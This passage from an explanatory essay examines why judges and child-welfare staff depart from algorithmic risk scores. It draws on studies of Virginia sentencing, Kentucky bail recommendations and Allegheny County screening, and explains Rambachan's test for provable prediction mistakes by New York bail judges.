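Moving prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring people should have reduced reoffending, but there is no good evidence that it did. In the 2019 analysis, the share of people convicted of a new felony within three years rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points (standard error 0.5, reported in the appendix), which could easily be chance.

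Leniency toward the young may be part of the reason. After the tool arrived, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that this increase would have been 15 points if judges had fully complied with the recommendations. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The size of the overall reduction is uncertain. Three of the four alternative simulations in the appendix show incarceration falling by 7 to 19 points, and the fourth shows it rising by 5.

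The score was also too weak a predictor to prevent much crime, even if judges followed it closely. When one defendant reoffended and another did not, the reoffender had the higher score only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more sophisticated model with more data reached 59%. Overriding such a score does little harm to public safety, so the failure to reduce reoffending is weak evidence about judges' aims or skill.

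Not all the departures were lenient. With the same controls used to find that young defendants received 23% shorter sentences, Black defendants received sentences about an eighth longer than other defendants with the same score. Differences in reoffending that the first score missed are unlikely to explain this gap, because the second risk score used race as a predictor. If the leniency toward young defendants reflects an aim the algorithm left out, the harshness toward Black defendants may also reflect such an aim, though one that no judge is entitled to pursue.

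### A new recommendation with the same prediction

Some judges also want protection from blame. After Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, sentences for rape became about 24% shorter, even though the score could only raise the top of the recommended range. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score makes a lenient sentence easier to defend if the offender later reoffends.

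Kentucky provides a cleaner test of whether a recommendation matters in itself. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in June 2011. Bail judges there already saw each defendant's predicted risk. From that month, they also saw a recommendation not to set money bail if the risk was low or moderate. The predictions stayed the same, but decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points in these cases, or by about half. (In the version on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright puts the increase for cases near the cutoff at 30% to 40%.)

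Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature that wrote the recommendation. Judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's policy. Either way, a recommendation can change how often judges set money bail without giving them new information about who is dangerous. Judges who rarely override may therefore agree with the predictions, or may only feel safer following the recommendations.

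### Black and white children in Allegheny County

Racial equality is another aim that a risk score may leave out. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny County's hotline staff with those the county's screening tool would have made alone. GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota, published a summary under the same title, with figures from an extended analysis that cover August 2016 to May 2018.

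| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool alone** | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| **Staff using the tool** | 50% | 43% | 7 points |

The staff's decisions were clearly less unequal. But following the tool alone would have meant investigating more children of both races, so part of the difference in the gaps could come from the different cutoffs. A fairer comparison would raise the tool's cutoff until it selected as many children as the staff did. The period also overlaps with the software fault that gave many families the wrong score, so staff may sometimes have been overriding a wrong score.

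When the researchers showed staff these results and asked for an explanation, a few said they had deliberately tried to reduce racial disparities. Most said the smaller gap was a side effect of looking at a family's whole situation. They thought the tool scored families with many official records too high, counting past reports, criminal cases and public medical care, and that Black families tend to have more of these records. One said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

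That is a claim about prediction. Most of these workers believed that old records exaggerate the danger to children, though they could be wrong about that. They were not knowingly accepting more danger in exchange for equality. The most natural example of an omitted aim is therefore largely a disagreement about risk, with greater equality as a by-product.

It is difficult to say how much the smaller gap reduced accuracy, if at all, because nobody learned what an investigation would have led to in the cases staff closed.

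*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) dismisses the comparison with the tool alone as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The paper compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Before, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half.

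Using the tool may make staff decisions less unequal even if the tool alone would be more unequal than the staff. Before the tool existed, staff were 6 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child who would have had the same score. The tool set the same default for high-scoring children of both races, which left staff less room to treat them differently, and the gap narrowed mostly among those children.

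Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that errors in both directions became less common for Black and white children, judging by later removals. This supports giving staff the tool but, as with the Colorado and Northampton trials, it doesn't show how much their overrides helped or harmed.

### A test for prediction mistakes

Almost any decision can be explained by some aim. A judge who releases riskier people than she detains might care about their age, their jobs or their children. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that some set of preferences will always explain a judge's decisions if every recorded fact about a defendant can affect what she wants and she could have had useful private information.

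In his test, the researcher therefore first limits the preferences by dividing the recorded facts into two kinds. Some, such as age, may change how much the judge minds releasing someone who will miss court and how much she minds detaining someone who would have turned up. The rest, such as earlier missed court dates, may affect only her estimate of the risk. The researcher then checks whether any preferences of this form, combined with any private information, could make her decisions the best choices for someone with accurate beliefs.

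Here is an invented example with two groups of defendants of the same age and race. The judge sees 100 people in each.

| | Missed court in the past | Never missed court |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | 60 | 80 |
| **Of those, missed court this time** | 24 (40%) | 7 (9%) |
| **Detained** | 40 | 20 |

Nobody knows how many of the 20 detained people in the right-hand column would have missed court, but we can get an upper limit from a more lenient judge's decisions. Suppose the lenient judge sees 100 similar people who have never missed court and releases 96, of whom 9 then miss it. Even if the other four would all have missed court, the total is 13 in 100. The same limit applies to the first judge's 100 defendants. Seven of the people she released missed court, so at most 6 of the 20 she detained, or 30%, would have done so.

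She has therefore released a group with an average risk of 40% and detained a group with an average risk of 30% or less. She can't have been releasing everyone below a single risk cutoff and detaining everyone above it. The released group's average would have to be below the cutoff and the detained group's above it, so the cutoff would have to be both at least 40% and at most 30%.

Her private information doesn't change this comparison, because she had already used whatever she learned in the courtroom to choose whom to release, and the 40% and the 30% are the results. If she had jailed ten of the released people in the left-hand column, chosen at random, and released ten of the detained people in the right-hand column, she could have expected about four fewer missed court dates from the first group and at most three more from the second, with the same number of people in jail.

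In general, a judge passes if, for every pair of groups *g* and *h* that share the facts allowed to affect her aims,

missed-court rate of released people in *g* ≤ highest possible missed-court rate of detained people in *h*

The test detects only provable mistakes. If the lenient judge had released 90 people instead of 96, and 8 had missed court, the upper limit would be 18 in 100. Up to 11 of the 20 detained people (55%) could then have missed court, and the first judge would pass. Passing would not show whether she had excellent private information or was guessing.

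### Which preferences the test rules out

If the columns are relabeled "under 25" and "25 and over" and the numbers stay the same, the judge releases young people with a 40% risk and detains older people with a risk of at most 30%. This is no longer a mistake if the researcher allows age to affect the judge's aims, because the judge may tolerate more risk from the young, as Virginia's judges seem to. The researcher then checks for contradictions only within each age group. If the researcher insists that age can matter only as a predictor, the same judge fails the test.

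So a failed test means that the judge mispredicted or that she had an aim the researcher had excluded. In the first version of the example, she could fail the test without mispredicting if she minded a missed court date less when the defendant had missed one before. That would be a strange preference, so it seems safe to exclude it.

Unrecorded facts are more troublesome, because the test allows them to affect only the judge's prediction. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) gives family circumstances as an example. A single mother might be more likely than most people to miss court because she has nobody to look after her children, and the judge might also be more reluctant to jail her for their sake. If such cases were common and the data didn't record family circumstances, a judge who predicted perfectly could fail the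 test.

The main version of the test also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome being predicted. That assumption is reasonable for bail but not for child protection, where an investigation is supposed to make the child safer. Rambachan extends the theory to such cases, but researchers would also have to work out how each investigation affects the child's safety.

### New York's busiest judges

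Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most bail cases in New York City between 2008 and 2013, each with at least 5,000 cases. He divided the defendants in each combination of race and age group into ten levels of predicted risk, and used the most lenient fifth of judges to set the upper limits. He used the same records as Kleinberg and colleagues and calculated the risk predictions afterwards, so the judges never saw them.

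At least 20% of the judges failed the test when it allowed their aims to depend on the defendant's race and age. The figure was 32% when it allowed their aims to depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony. The test covered 25 judges, so these figures are corrected for the chance that some would fail by bad luck. Without that correction, about half failed.

The test allowed for the possibility that race affected a judge's aims, so even prejudice of that kind could not explain these judges' decisions. They seem to have reacted too little to the recorded facts, treating the safest and the riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. The largest contradictions all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and the test found none in the middle.

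The results also depended heavily on the choice of outcome. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. When they allowed judges to differ in how much they cared about missed court dates, nonviolent crimes and violent crimes, at least 20% failed. Some of the drop may be because the second test is less able to detect mistakes. But a researcher who used only the first definition could have blamed many judges for poor prediction when they were just more worried about some kinds of misconduct than others.

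Rambachan's 20% is the share of judges whose mistakes he could prove under very forgiving assumptions, so it isn't directly comparable to the finding that 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. It is strong evidence that omitted aims and private information cannot explain every disagreement between judges and algorithms. We can infer much less from it about how well the other 80% of judges predict.

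### Recording aims separately from predictions

It would be most useful to record the decision-maker's own estimate of the risk separately from her decision. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave both, but judges and caseworkers rarely do. Suppose a judge goes against the recommendation and gives probation to 200 young defendants whose scores imply a 45% chance of reoffending. Her own estimates would help show whether she thought the risk was lower or chose probation for another reason.

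| Her average estimate of their risk | Share who reoffend | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | She has a different aim |
| 20% | 45% | She predicted wrongly |
| 20% | 20% | She knew something the score left out |

A researcher who recorded only decisions and reoffending could not tell the first two rows apart. The judge should write down her estimate before she decides, because afterwards she might choose a number that makes the decision look reasonable. She should probably give one estimate before she sees the score and another after, to show whether the score changed her mind. The researcher would still need lenient judges or a lottery to learn what the people the judge imprisons against a recommendation would have done if released.

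Written reasons help if they are specific. "Too young for prison" states an aim, while "has moved away from the friends he stole with" is a prediction that someone can check. When the reasons are written also matters, since Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers rationalized their disagreements with a score by pointing to its supposed flaws. Virginia requires a written justification when a sentence falls outside the guidelines. But when it added diversion as an option, the usual jail term still fell within the guidelines, so a judge who ignored a recommendation for diversion and gave that term did not have to explain why.

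Researchers would also need the score and the recommendation as they appeared at the time of the decision, because Kentucky's judges responded to a new recommendation even though the prediction was the same. They would need outcomes that reflect the other aims, such as whether a defendant kept his job or a child stayed safely at home, and facts that might make a judge more lenient. If courts recorded which defendants were the only carer for a child, for example, a researcher could rerun Rambachan's test, letting the judge's aims depend on that fact, and see whether the judge's apparent mistakes disappeared.
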